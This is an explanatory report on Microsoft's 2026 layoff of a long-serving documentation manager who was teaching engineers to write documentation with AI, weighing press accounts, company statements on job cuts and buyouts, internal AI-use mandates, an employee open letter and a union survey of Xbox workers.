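# The 2026 layoff of a 24-year Microsoft employee who was teaching engineers to use AI

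## The layoff and how it was reported

Laura Williams spent 24 years in software documentation and was a Principal Knowledge Engineering Manager at Microsoft until September 2026. By the fullest account, Microsoft told her on 22 September that it was laying her off, and her employment ended the next day. She had been teaching the company's engineers to write documentation with AI, and she was running a training session when she received the invitation to the meeting where she got the news. She wrote about the layoff on social media. News outlets in India and Hungary reported the story in late November, and one blamed AI for her dismissal in its headline.

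A layoff is a dismissal in which the employer removes the job for reasons other than the worker's conduct. The worker has no choice, unlike in a voluntary exit offer, where the employer pays eligible staff who choose to leave. Microsoft made such an offer to 60,000 workers in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 workers as it pours money into AI*, but Williams was already gone.

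### What a documentation manager does

Williams worked with the teams that write the technical documentation (guides and reference pages) for two Microsoft products, Intune and Purview. Companies use Intune to manage the phones and laptops their staff work on. For example, an administrator can require a passcode on every device, install an app on all of them, or erase a lost phone remotely. Purview is for data governance, which includes labeling files as confidential, stopping staff from emailing them to outsiders, and keeping records for as long as the law requires. The documentation's readers are mostly professionals who manage other people's devices and data, so mistakes in it can be harmful. An administrator who follows a wrong instruction about erasing devices may erase the wrong ones.

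Writers have to keep such pages correct as the software changes. When engineers alter a setting, a writer has to notice that a page is now wrong, find out from the engineers how the setting behaves, explain it to readers who have never seen the code, test the steps, and publish the new page in time for the release. A documentation manager runs this process, decides which changes matter most and who writes about them, sets the pages' shared structure and style, and answers for their accuracy. "Knowledge engineering", the phrase in Williams's title, usually means organising what a company knows so that people and software can find and use it, a slightly broader job than managing documentation.

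Engineers can use AI for several of these steps. A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to instructions. An engineer can give it the code for a new setting and an existing page as a pattern, and ask it to draft a new page. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent could watch the code repository, where a team stores its code and the history of changes, for altered settings. It could then find the pages that describe those settings, rewrite the outdated paragraphs and send the result to an engineer for approval.

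In both arrangements, an engineer does, or at least approves, work that a specialist writer used to do. This is task transfer, in which work moves from a specialist to another worker who can now do it with AI. It is not full automation, because a person still spends time on the page and takes responsibility for it, but the effect on the specialist may be much the same.

Williams's teaching looks like a case of task transfer. According to Business Today's *Microsoft employee spent 24 years at the company, got laid off* (2026), she was helping engineering teams understand how to use AI tools to create their own documentation. If engineers write their own pages, a company may need fewer writers, or it may still need its current writers for other work, such as checking a larger volume of drafts and teaching engineers the method. Her teaching is therefore a reason to take the AI explanation seriously,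 but it doesn't show whether AI reduced the need for writers in her own department.

### From the training session to the last day

The most detailed account is in Hungarian, on a technology news site: itmania.hu's *Éppen a mesterséges intelligencia használatát oktatta, amikor közölték vele, hogy elbocsátják*, which appeared on 27 November 2026. (The title means, roughly, "She was just teaching the use of artificial intelligence when they told her they were dismissing her".) The order of events there is as follows:

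- Williams was giving engineers a 90-minute session on producing documentation with AI.
- During the session she received an invitation to a meeting. Its title, in the Hungarian version, was something like "business briefing of special importance".
- At the meeting, Microsoft told her that she was losing her job. This was on 22 September 2026.
- Her employment ended on 23 September.

The Hungarian headline and the one in Business Today both say she was laid off while teaching. In the body of the Hungarian article, only the meeting invitation arrives during the session, and she gets the news later, at the meeting. The itmania.hu article does not say how much later, whether the session was also on 22 September, or whether Microsoft paid her in place of a longer notice period.

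Williams then wrote a farewell thanking her former colleagues. She highlighted her work with the Intune and Purview teams among her achievements and remarked on the irony of the timing.

Business Today reports that Williams worked at Microsoft for 24 years. itmania.hu does too, but when paraphrasing Williams, it gives 24 years as the length of her career in software documentation. The simplest reading is that she spent that whole career at Microsoft.

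### Where the press accounts differ

Three days before the Hungarian article, the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) published a different version in India. Its headline is about a Microsoft employee's anguish that a single email had ended 24 years of hard work. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither links to Williams's own post. The Hungarian page instead embeds a Facebook post by an account called jist.india.

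| | Andhrajyothy, 24 November | itmania.hu, 27 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First name | "Galara" | Laura |
| Job title | Principal Knowledge Engineering Manager | Principal Knowledge Engineering Manager |
| What she was teaching | A special training programme on AI | A 90-minute session for engineers on AI-based documentation |
| How the news reached her | By email | At a meeting, after an invitation |
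| Date of the layoff | None ("recently") | Notice on 22 September, employment over the next day |
| Her view of the ending | Humiliating | Ironic, and an especially emphatic close to her career |
| Thanks to colleagues | No mention | Yes |
| AI as the cause | No | In the headline only |
| Comment from Microsoft on her case | None | None |

The Hungarian version is probably right about the email. Business Today, which published within half an hour of Andhrajyothy on 24 November, also reports an unexpected meeting invitation. Such invitations normally arrive by email, so a hurried writer could easily have reported an email about a meeting as an email about a dismissal. Microsoft has also dismissed people at unexpected meetings before. According to an earlier Business Today article (2025), a product manager with 31 years at the company received a sudden invitation in May 2025 and learned at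 the meeting, along with about 120 others, that his job was gone. This is not evidence about Williams's own meeting, but it suggests that such a dismissal would be ordinary for Microsoft.

The disagreement over her tone is harder to resolve. Andhrajyothy puts the word "humiliating" inside a quotation, in Telugu, from someone who presumably wrote in English. itmania.hu paraphrases, and its adjective, *nyomatékos*, means "emphatic" or "forceful". Quite possibly both are attempts at the same English phrase. Until the original wording is to hand, it would be unwise to attribute either adjective to her, and "humiliating" is the riskier of the two because it implies a grievance. The thanks to colleagues are on firmer ground, since Business Today mentions them as well. (They don't rule out a grievance, of course. People can thank their colleagues and resent their employer in the same message.)

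The articles also make it easy to get the month of the layoff and Williams's gender wrong. The layoff happened in September, but the press noticed it nine weeks later, in November. Andhrajyothy calls the dismissal "recent", so someone who read only that article would naturally put it in the wrong month. Williams is a woman, as the feminine form of "employee" in the Telugu headline shows. Hungarian has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a machine translation of the Hungarian article may well call her "he".

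The three articles all appear to rely on Williams's own description of her dismissal, so they do not independently confirm one another. This matters little for the basic facts. Williams was in a position to know her job title, what she was teaching and when her employment ended, and former colleagues could easily expose a false claim to have lost a senior job at Microsoft. She was much less able to know the company's reasons.

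### Why Microsoft chose her

Microsoft has made no known public comment on her case, but employers rarely discuss individual dismissals. Andhrajyothy's article ends by mentioning the 4,800 layoffs Microsoft announced in July but doesn't connect Williams to them. Microsoft announced those layoffs eleven weeks before she got her notice, and most of them were in Xbox and gaming, according to Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done*.

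According to the full Hungarian headline, Microsoft dismissed Williams "because of AI". The article contains no evidence for this, such as a statement from a manager, an internal document, or a claim by Williams that AI was the reason. It ends by raising fair, general questions about how corporate use of AI affects job security and about the position of specialists who help automate work that people used to do, but the headline treats them as already answered.

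The timing has almost no bearing on why Williams was laid off. A company has to decide on a layoff before it schedules the meeting to announce it, so nothing that happened in those 90 minutes can have caused it. The clash suggests only that whoever sent the invitation did not know what she was doing at that hour, or did not think it mattered. If engineers on Intune and Purview had already taken over most of the drafting by the summer, and Microsoft then cut the documentation staff, that would be decent evidence that the transfer of tasks led to the layoff. Neither itmania.hu nor Andhrajyothy says whether this happened.

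Her role as a teacher of AI can support opposite conclusions. One is that she was handing over her department's work, and Microsoft needed the department less as the handover went on. The other is that a company eager for its engineers to use AI had every reason to keep the person showing them how, so her dismissal must have had another cause, such as a merger of two teams, a decision to remove a layer of managers, or a budget cut made without regard to what individuals were working on. In any of these cases, Williams would have received the same invitation and heard much the same words on the day.

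The facts needed to tell these explanations apart are not public. The most useful would be the criteria Microsoft used to select people and what happened to the rest of her group. A reorganisation becomes more likely if the writers stayed and only the manager left, while the headline becomes more plausible if the writers left too and engineers now produce the pages with AI. It would also help to know whether Microsoft has since hired anyone to do her work.

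Her case also can't show how common such layoffs are. It reached newspapers in at least two countries because of the timing of one meeting invitation. Newspapers would not have covered an employee who taught the same session and kept her job, or a documentation manager whom Microsoft laid off at an unremarkable time. Her account does establish that Microsoft cut the job of an experienced documentation manager while she was teaching engineers to do part of that work with AI.

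## What Microsoft says about its job cuts

Microsoft has not explained why it laid Williams off, but it has explained its job cuts in general in published staff memos and calls with investors. It announced three programmes in 2026: an early retirement offer in April, about 4,800 layoffs in July and the voluntary exit offer in October. Williams lost her job in September, between the layoffs and the exit offer.

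### The July layoffs

In *The latest in our company transformation*, Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, told employees on 6 July that the company was eliminating around 4,800 roles, about 2.1% of its global workforce. Most of the cuts were in Xbox, the games business, and the Commercial organisation, which sells to companies and other large customers.

Accounts differ on how many of the jobs were in Xbox. Endicott says most of them were. ABC News' *Microsoft is laying off 4,800 workers* (2026) reports that Xbox was cutting 1,600 jobs in the July round, a third of the total, and planned to cut 1,600 more by the end of June 2027. The claim that most of the jobs were in Xbox may come from adding the later cuts to the July ones.

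Microsoft gave ordinary commercial reasons for the Xbox cuts. "Our business today is not healthy," wrote Asha Sharma, the head of Xbox. She cited disappointing results from its game subscription service and competition from smaller studios. The revenue figures support this. In the quarter to June, Xbox revenue fell 10% while the whole company's rose 18%, according to the transcript of the July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026).

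Coleman linked the cuts in the Commercial organisation to the new Microsoft Frontier Company, which will place 6,000 engineers and industry specialists with customers to build AI systems. AI figures in this explanation as a product Microsoft sells. The company wants fewer of the people who sold its older products and more who can install the new ones. This explanation has no obvious connection to documentation for Intune or Purview.

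Coleman also wrote that Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year, including 500 in July, and that, where it can, it does this instead of laying people off. It is unknown whether Microsoft looked for such a role for Williams.

### Two statements about AI

In the memo's most quoted passage, Coleman wrote that the roles eliminated that day "are not being replaced by AI". She added that AI is changing how work gets done and that "Some of the tasks we do every day can now be automated". ABC News and Endicott both chose the part about AI changing work for their headlines. There are at least two reasons why her statements can both be true, although they sound contradictory.

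One is that the denial is about 4,800 particular roles, while the remark about automation is about work across the whole company. For example, Microsoft could close a games team because of poor sales in the same week that its accountants start using AI to match invoices to payments.

The other reason is that AI can reduce the number of people a company needs without taking over anyone's whole job. For example, ten writers on a team might each spend 30% of the week on first drafts. If engineers start drafting the pages themselves with a language model, that frees as much time as three writers work in a week. The company could then cut three jobs and divide those writers' remaining work among the other seven. An executive could honestly say that AI replaced nobody, because no AI system does any of the three jobs from start to finish, but the three writers would have kept their jobs without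 it.

This example is invented, but it is the version of the AI explanation that best fits Williams's work, and Coleman's denial doesn't rule it out. The denial is decent evidence against a cruder version, such as Microsoft replacing a support desk with a chatbot. Coleman was writing to more than 200,000 colleagues, some of whom would have known if an AI system had taken over a whole team's work. Microsoft could also have avoided the subject, as it had the year before. When OPB (2025), a public broadcaster in Oregon, covered the May 2025 layoffs, the company did not respond to questions about whether AI had played a role.

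Coleman's remark about automation is less informative. She did not name the tasks, the departments that do them or the hours saved, or say whether managers had counted on those savings when they decided how many people to keep. The last point matters most for layoffs, because if AI saves a team five hours a week and its managers give it five more hours of work, nobody loses a job.

The denial also applies only to the roles that Microsoft eliminated on 6 July. Williams got her notice eleven weeks later, so the denial doesn't rule out AI in her case. Coleman's warning of "more changes ahead" is more relevant to her. Coleman wrote that other parts of the business would need to make similar changes, so staff outside Xbox and sales had some warning of more cuts, though not of where or when.

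### The two voluntary programmes

The retirement offer in April was for long-serving staff in the United States. About 8,750 people were eligible, or about 7% of the company's US workforce, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026), and Microsoft had never made an offer on that scale. Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI* reported that the company planned to send the details on 7 May and give eligible staff 30 days to decide. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft expected the programme to cost $900 million.

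More than 30% of those eligible accepted, which is more than 2,625 people. *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026) puts the number at around 3,000. In July, chief financial officer Amy Hood told investors that the programme had cost less than expected.

The voluntary exit offer followed on 26 October and was open to about 60,000 people, roughly 27% of the 223,000 Microsoft employed at the end of June. Unlike the spring programme, it had no age or length-of-service requirement (MK, 2026, *Microsoft offers voluntary exit to 60,000 employees, no age or tenure bar*). It also covered more senior staff than the spring programme. Microsoft's job levels start at 59 for new entrants, and the offer went up to level 70, which includes vice presidents.

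Employees could accept the buyout only if their team was included, and Microsoft did not publish a list of those teams. *Microsoft's 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026) reports that a source told Reuters the offer covered finance, human resources, Xbox, Windows and devices, and the teams behind Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The source said marketing, commercial business and security teams were excluded.

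The buyout payment depends on length of service. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, reports that employees in the United States who leave get at least eight weeks' pay, along with continued stock vesting, health care and career services. Terms elsewhere depend on local law. Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments*, gives a scale first published by Business Insider: one week's pay for every six months of service at level 64 or below, and two weeks' pay at levels 65 to 67. On this scale, an employee with ten years of service would get 20 weeks' pay at level 64 and 40 weeks' pay at level 65.

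A Microsoft spokesperson told Herrera that these terms were consistent with the company's standard separation packages. If so, someone who takes the offer and leaves voluntarily gets about what a laid-off colleague would get.

| | Retirement programme, April | Voluntary exit offer, October | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | United States | United States, Canada, India, United Kingdom | Bloomberg; John |
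| Highest job level | 67 | 70 | GeekWire; John |
| Age and service | Age plus years of service of at least 70 | No requirement | GeekWire; MK |
| Who could not apply | Staff on sales incentive plans | Teams not taking part | Washington Examiner; John |
| Deadline | 30 days after the details | First week of December | Washington Examiner; Herrera |
| Share accepting | More than 30% | Under 5% expected | Coleman; John |

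The expected 5% would be at most 3,000 people. Microsoft bases this forecast on similar offers at other companies, where 3% to 5% of staff accepted. Millward mentions 18,000 departures, a figure based on the spring acceptance rate. That rate seems unlikely to be repeated, because the spring programme paid more generously and selected people by age and long service, many of whom were presumably thinking about retirement already. Both estimates date from October, before the deadline, and people who accept do not leave until 31 December.

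### September, between the layoffs and the exit offer

According to the dates in itmania.hu's account, Williams left Microsoft 33 days before the company announced the exit offer. People outside the company can't tell whether she would have qualified if she had stayed, because eligibility depended on her team and job level.

No press report of a larger round of layoffs in September has turned up, and Millward's late October summary of Microsoft's 2026 job cuts lists nothing between the July layoffs and the exit offer. This is only weak evidence that Williams was laid off alone, because large employers often cut a few jobs at a time without announcing it, and newspapers rarely report it. The layoff notices that employers file with US state governments would be a better source, although the law requires them only for larger cuts.

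Her layoff may have been a late part of the July programme, which Coleman said would also change the structure of engineering teams across the company. It may instead have been part of a small, unannounced reorganisation in September, or Microsoft may have cut only her post.

The timing suggests that Microsoft wanted to eliminate this particular job. An offer to 60,000 people must have taken weeks to prepare, so somebody at the company was probably working on it in September. If Microsoft had only wanted fewer employees, it could have waited to see who volunteered to leave. A voluntary offer is a poor way to remove a specific job, because the person who holds it may decide to stay. This reasoning fails if the people who decided on her layoff did not know about the offer, or if her team was never going to take part.

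### Rival explanations for the cuts

Microsoft's headcount has hardly fallen, and any explanation of its job cuts has to account for that. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University whom John interviewed, put the headcount at about 144,000 in 2019 and 228,000 in 2024. In June 2026 it was 223,000, down 5,000 from a year earlier, even though Microsoft had announced 9,000 layoffs in July 2025. The company must have hired several thousand more people than it lost through ordinary resignations and retirements. Phillips said that "they have been hiring while they have been laying people off".

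Microsoft seems to be changing which people it employs. If AI were replacing workers in every department, total headcount would probably have fallen faster. But revenue grew 18% in the year to June, and Microsoft might once have needed many more people to handle that growth, so AI could be holding down hiring without causing a large fall in headcount.

Four explanations are in circulation: automation, the cost of data centres, the removal of management layers and a change of business priorities.

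There is little public evidence beyond Coleman's remark that automation led to the job cuts. In April 2025, chief executive Satya Nadella said AI was writing up to 30% of the company's code, according to OPB, but that figure doesn't measure the effect on jobs. Millward cites analysts at the bank KeyBanc, who calculated that revenue per employee rose from $1.1 million to $1.5 million in a year. The starting figure looks too low, because Microsoft's reported growth rate and headcount imply about $1.23 million, so the rise was nearer 20% than 35%.

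Even a 20% rise in revenue per employee doesn't show that AI is doing employees' work. Revenue from Azure, which rents out computing power, grew 41% over the year. When Microsoft opens a data centre and rents it out, revenue per employee rises even if everyone in the documentation department works as before.

Internal records could show whether Williams lost her job because of automation. The most useful record would be a staffing plan from before September that assumed AI would reduce the hours of documentation work. The plan would have to predate the layoff because a manager could cite AI afterwards to justify a decision made for other reasons.

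Many commentators have linked the cuts to the cost of data centres. Capital spending, which is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers, reached $45.2 billion in the quarter to September. This was 30% more than a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Net income for the same quarter was $36.63 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Capital spending was larger than profit, but this isn't a sign that Microsoft was short of cash, because companies subtract the cost of a server from profit over the years they expect to use it. In the quarter to June, Microsoft's operations brought in $55.4 billion in cash and it paid $35.8 billion for property and equipment, which left $19.6 billion.

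Layoffs on this scale could not pay for the data centres. If each of the 4,800 jobs cost $300,000 a year in pay and benefits, which is a guess and probably a high one, cutting them would save about $1.4 billion a year. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), another Chinese report on the results, gives a forecast of roughly $170 billion for Microsoft's capital spending in 2026, which is about $1.4 billion every three days.

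A more plausible version of the argument is that the cuts help protect Microsoft's operating margin, the share of revenue left as profit after the costs of running the business, which investors watch. Data centres lower the margin as their cost gradually reaches the accounts. This now happens faster because about three quarters of the spending goes on short-lived equipment such as processors, whereas a year earlier the share was half. In July, Microsoft's Hood told investors to expect the margin to fall by less than one percentage point over the coming year. One point of the company's $331 billion annual revenue is $3.3 billion, so a saving of $1.4 billion would offset about 0.4 of a point, enough to matter to a finance department. KeyBanc's analysts attributed the exit offer to this kind of effort to protect margins, and *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake*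 (Bramwell, 2026) similarly described a company trying to control labour costs while avoiding layoffs.

If this was why Williams lost her job, there should be an instruction from the finance department setting each division a savings target. The cuts should also be similar in size in teams that use AI heavily and teams that hardly use it.

Removing management layers is the explanation that best fits Williams's job title. In April 2025 Hood told investors that Microsoft was "reducing layers with fewer managers" (Fortune, 2025). This can save a lot of money without changing the work below. If managers who each lead five people lead ten instead, the company needs half as many managers for the same number of writers. The October offer, which went as high as vice presidents, is compatible with Microsoft wanting fewer senior staff.

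But Microsoft's headcount totals do not separate managers from other staff, so outsiders cannot tell how far this has gone. Someone with "manager" in their title may not lead a team, and neither itmania.hu nor Andhrajyothy mentions how many people, if any, reported to Williams. Organisation charts from August and October would show whether any writers who reported to her moved to another manager.

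There is good evidence that priorities changed across the company as a whole, since Microsoft was shrinking Xbox while building up the Frontier Company. That explanation fits Williams's case less well, because Purview, at least, appears to be in demand. On the July call, Nadella said Purview had audited more than 50 billion customer interactions with Copilot, up nearly 360% in a year.

Nadella listed Purview among Microsoft's security products, and security teams were reportedly left out of the exit offer. John reads the exclusions as a rough guide to where Microsoft wants to keep people. Williams's post may not have been in the security organisation. If it was, Microsoft cut it a month before leaving her colleagues out of the offer, which would count against the idea that her part of the company had become unimportant. Documentation could still have become a lower priority within it. Budgets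 would show whether spending on documentation fell while other spending on the same products rose.

These explanations can also combine. Finance might ask every division for savings to protect the margin. The head of one division might then choose to cut documentation, because engineers can now write first drafts with AI, and eliminate a manager's post there to keep the writers. Three people at Microsoft could then honestly give three different reasons for the same layoff. Changed priorities and cost control are the best-supported explanations for the company's cuts in general, while automation and the removal of a management layer both fit the work Williams did.

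### How far to rely on the company's statements

Microsoft is the best source for its own numbers, because it knows how many people it employs and what it spends, and its executives face legal penalties for misleading investors about either. The numbers still need careful reading. For example, the 32% rise in quarterly net income comes partly from Microsoft's stake in the AI company OpenAI, which had caused Microsoft a large loss a year earlier. Excluding that stake, net income rose 18%, according to Xinhua.

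Microsoft's forecast for capital spending in 2026 fell from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July because of a change in accounting. The company decided to spread the cost of its data centres over 25 years instead of 15, and as a result some future leases no longer count as capital spending. Hood said the company's plans had not otherwise changed.

Microsoft is much less reliable about its motives, because it has an interest in what people believe. It wants staff to feel secure enough to stay and keep working, and it wants investors to see that it controls costs. In the spring, Hood told investors that headcount would keep falling through the year to June 2027, GeekWire reported. In October a spokesperson told John that the exit offer was not meant to reduce the workforce significantly. Each audience heard the statement it would prefer, though the two are compatible, since 3,000 departures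 would be little more than 1% of the workforce.

Microsoft also sells AI as a way to save labour. On the July call, Nadella promoted Copilot by citing a trial at NHS England, the English health service, where it saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day, nearly a tenth of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. The company has a commercial reason to tell customers that AI saves a lot of work. It also had a reason to tell its own staff, three weeks before the call, that AI was not replacing them. Both statements could be true, but Microsoft would have wanted to make them whatever had led to the layoffs.

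Managers' internal documents would be better evidence, because managers would have written them to decide whom to lay off, not to reassure anyone. Such documents probably exist. Moran, a specialist whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about the retirement programme, explained that layoffs can require an employer to evaluate each employee's skills and performance to reduce the risk of lawsuits. If Microsoft did this in September, it has a written record of why it chose Williams's post.

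## What staff say about adopting and teaching AI

Microsoft keeps its layoff records private, but some of its staff have publicly described how AI is changing their work. The account closest to Williams's case is *Goodbye, Microsoft* by Randolph West (2026), another documentation specialist. West was responsible for all of Microsoft's documentation for SQL Server, its database software, and left the company 23 days after Williams.

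### A documentation specialist who resigned

West, a Senior Content Developer, announced the departure on a personal blog on 5 October and said it was a resignation, not a layoff. West's last day, after nearly five years at Microsoft, was 16 October, ten days before the company announced the voluntary exit offer.

West wrote that, once ChatGPT came out in 2022, it was only a matter of time before language models ended technical writing as a full-time job. Since then, West had seen people laid off, including members of West's own team. West had no enthusiasm for "shepherding agentic workflows", which presumably means supervising AI agents as they draft and update pages. West also mentioned having to use some tools built on language models.

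West's post is more reliable on whether teammates had lost their jobs and whether a tool was compulsory, because West would know both. West did not write how many people were laid off, when, or what reason Microsoft gave them. West also never states a cause for the layoffs, though readers could easily infer one because they come one sentence after the prediction about technical writing. Some of those colleagues may have lost their jobs in the large rounds of 2025 or 2026, for reasons unrelated to AI.

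West was predicting the end of technical writing as a full-time job, and was well placed to do so, having seen both the tools and the staffing from inside. But West had also just decided to leave, and people tend to believe in their reasons for a decision like that.

Williams was teaching engineers to produce documentation themselves, while the arrangement West expected, and disliked, would keep a specialist in charge of the pages, directing AI agents. Both reduce the hours specialists spend writing, but under West's version the company still needs someone who knows the documentation. Microsoft's product teams may have been trying different methods, so West's experience with SQL Server is only a rough guide to what happened on Intune and Purview.

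West's departure points to a way AI could shrink a documentation department without layoffs, and so without showing up in layoff counts. Someone whose job changes into one they don't want may leave, and the company can then choose not to replace them.

West is not against automation. At Microsoft, West built scripts that handled part of the team's workload, and still uses language models to write unit tests (small programs that check whether other code works). But West argues that nobody should expect a language model to make decisions, because it picks each word by probability and can answer the same request differently each time. That doesn't follow, because a model could produce text this way and still make good decisions. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the forecast, since a careful employer would keep its writers to check the output if models were unfit to make decisions.

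### Microsoft's rules on using AI

West's mention of compulsory tools is consistent with an internal email that Julia Liuson, president of Microsoft's developer division, sent to managers in June 2025. In the email, which Business Insider obtained, she wrote that using AI was "no longer optional" in any role or at any level. *‘No Longer Optional’* (Davis, 2025) reports that Liuson told managers to count time spent using AI tools when reviewing staff performance, and that Microsoft was considering formal measures of AI use.

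UNLEASH's *‘AI is no longer optional’ at Microsoft* (2025), an article on a human resources news site, quotes a softer phrase from the same email, in which managers were to make AI use part of their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact". A manager following that wording can credit someone who uses AI rarely but well, whereas time spent using AI is easy to measure and to inflate.

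Liuson ran one division, so her email does not prove that the same rule applied to Williams or West. Other parts of the company did take similar steps:

- In September 2025 the chief executive of GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, confirmed that every employee there had to use AI tools daily, according to Storyboard18's *GitHub makes AI usage mandatory for all employees, says CEO Thomas Dohmke* (2025). (The remarks it quotes are about using GitHub itself, which is a slightly different rule.)
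- In May 2026 Microsoft told thousands of engineers who work on Windows, Outlook and other products which AI coding tool to use. According to Miami Herald's *Microsoft CEO sends a blunt message to IT workers*, the company was cancelling most of their licences for Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and moving them to a GitHub product by 30 June.

Adoption was still uneven in December 2026. Nadella said that not every team had "got the memo" on AI, as Arshad (2026) reports in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*. In an interview published in November, he had said that team sizes and ways of working would change, and presented the exit offer as giving staff more choice during the change, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Nadella Says AI Is Changing Teams Amid Exit Offer* (2026). Staff could reasonably conclude from this that teams that adopt AI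 well will shrink. That need not mean fewer jobs, since a company can run more small teams, but the 11-developer template does little to reassure staff on large teams.

The specialists UNLEASH interviewed disagreed about whether requiring staff to use AI works. Siobhan Savage, who runs the workforce software company Reejig, argued that when AI is optional, some teams change how they work and others don't. Kate Kurdziej, a consultant, warned of "AI theater", in which people use the tools to show compliance and get less done as a result. Most of the people in the article sell software or advice to personnel departments, and none offered data on Microsoft. Kurdziej's warning could be tested by checking whether recorded use rises after a mandate while output per person stays flat or falls.

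Two employment lawyers in the same article warned of the risk of discrimination. Ella Bond said that employees have not all had the same exposure to AI and do not learn at the same pace. Jemma Fairclough-Haynes said that an employer could face claims from staff who object to AI because of its effect on the environment.

### The open letter

By autumn 2026 some staff were objecting in public. On 6 November the New York Times brought an open letter from Microsoft workers to wide attention in its reporting on the exit offer. Other outlets followed three days later, with articles including Kerr's *Joyless and demoralizing* (2026) and Kanchwala's *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'*. Sakshi Post's *Microsoft Employees Revolt Against AI* (2026), citing the Times, reports that the letter had begun circulating inside the company before Microsoft announced the offer on 26 October. The announcement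 therefore didn't prompt the letter, though it probably explains much of the coverage.

The writers are current and former employees who call themselves "Concerned Microsoft Workers". Kanchwala reports that their group is also open to contractors, interns, vendors and staff of subsidiaries such as GitHub and LinkedIn. Sakshi Post does not give the number of signatures or include a response from Microsoft.

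On AI at work, the writers make these allegations:

- Managers push staff to use AI in almost every part of their jobs, often with little training and with no reason given except speed.
- Staff lose time learning new tools, correcting poor AI output and withdrawing features that do not work well.
- Morale has fallen since Microsoft stepped up its investment in AI. The writers also blame heavy workloads, repeated reorganisations and the risk that AI will replace them.

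Kerr quotes their central complaint: "Enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse."

They want employees to take part in decisions about how Microsoft builds and uses AI, and they want the company to stop linking AI use to rewards or reprimands. Their other demands concern community protections and Microsoft's 2030 environmental targets. Kanchwala also lists objections to secretive data centre projects and to contracts with the US immigration authorities and the Israeli military. A person might sign because of any one of these issues, so even many signatures would not show how many staff object to compulsory AI.

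The complaint about rewards and reprimands is credible, because it matches Liuson's email and West had independently described compulsory tools a month before. The complaint about training is more doubtful. *Applying AI at scale*, Microsoft's account of introducing Copilot to its own staff, describes basic training for everyone, extra coaching by role and region, and dashboards that show how much each team uses the tool, so that trainers can approach the teams that use it least. Both sides could be right, since a company can train people well on one assistant and then give them several newer tools with no preparation. The dashboards could also feel like surveillance to some teams, even if others find them helpful.

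In answer to the charge that workers have no say, Microsoft writes that it works closely with its works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in a number of European countries, to address their concerns about AI and follow the regulations. This arrangement doesn't cover staff in countries without works councils. In the United States, Microsoft formed a partnership on AI with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. In SHRM's *Microsoft and AFL-CIO Partner on Developing AI*, the MIT researcher Ben Armstrong said research had consistently found that involving workers can speed up a technology's adoption and reveal better uses for it. If so, meeting the signatories' main demand would also benefit Microsoft.

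### Who speaks up

An open letter attracts people who are angry enough to sign and fairly comfortable with writing. Amazon staff published a similar one in November 2025, complaining about forced AI use and job cuts. Fortune (2025) counted over 1,000 signatures, all unnamed, in a workforce of about 1.53 million, or roughly one employee in 1,500. The rest may have disagreed, agreed but feared for their jobs, or never seen the letter, and we can't tell from the signatures how many were in each group.

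Testimony that an employer publishes has the opposite bias. A page on Microsoft's website features its IT communications team, whose work is fairly close to documentation. Staff there say AI made them more efficient and creative, and one says it can't replace the value of human communicators. They may well mean it, but the company chose whom to feature, and few people would say on their employer's website that AI had made their job pointless.

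A third group of staff is worried but undecided about the exit offer. What We Will, a campaign group, has arranged an online meeting for Microsoft staff on 7 December, two days before what it says is the offer's deadline. Its *Microsoft Workers Solidarity Call* describes the choice as one between leaving on known terms and staying without knowing whether a later layoff will follow. One of the meeting's discussion circles is for "fence-sitters". What We Will wants to recruit these workers, so it has a reason to stress their anxiety, but Williams's layoff a month before the offer suggests that their fear has some basis.

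All of these people can report reliably on what happened to them, such as a new rule or an afternoon spent correcting a bad draft, but they are much less able to judge how common such experiences are.

### A survey of Xbox workers

A survey can correct for some of this because it includes people who would never have written a letter. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, worked with researchers at Cornell University and Western University to survey 759 video game workers in the United States and Canada between March and June 2026. The early results, in CWA's *Survey of Microsoft XBOX Video Game Workers on AI* (2026), cover 209 people at Microsoft's Xbox studios and 155 at other companies.

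| Share of respondents who | Microsoft | Other studios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| use generative AI at work | 46% | 32% |
| have high influence over how they use AI tools | 27% | 42% |
| have high influence over which AI tools they use | 15% | 35% |
| have high influence over how their team uses AI | 6% | 24% |
| think layoffs from automation or outsourcing are likely within two years | over 54% | under 35% |
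| think they are unlikely to lose their own job within 12 months | 46% | 37% |

Across both groups, 40% were extremely concerned that AI would replace some or all parts of their jobs, and another 20% were moderately concerned. These figures don't show how many feared a layoff, because "some or all parts" covers both a tester who expects AI to write bug reports and one who expects to be dismissed. The question about layoffs combines automation with outsourcing, so someone who expects Microsoft to send work to a cheaper studio abroad would answer yes even if they weren't thinking about AI.

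The results support the open letter's complaint about correcting AI output. Among respondents who use generative AI, 59% agreed that it creates extra work fixing mistakes, and half said it makes work more stressful. They were evenly divided on whether it makes work faster or easier. The sample is small, though. The usage rates imply about 146 users across the two groups, so the 59% is about 86 people. Most of them had used AI for less than a year, and some of the extra work may come from still learning how to use it.

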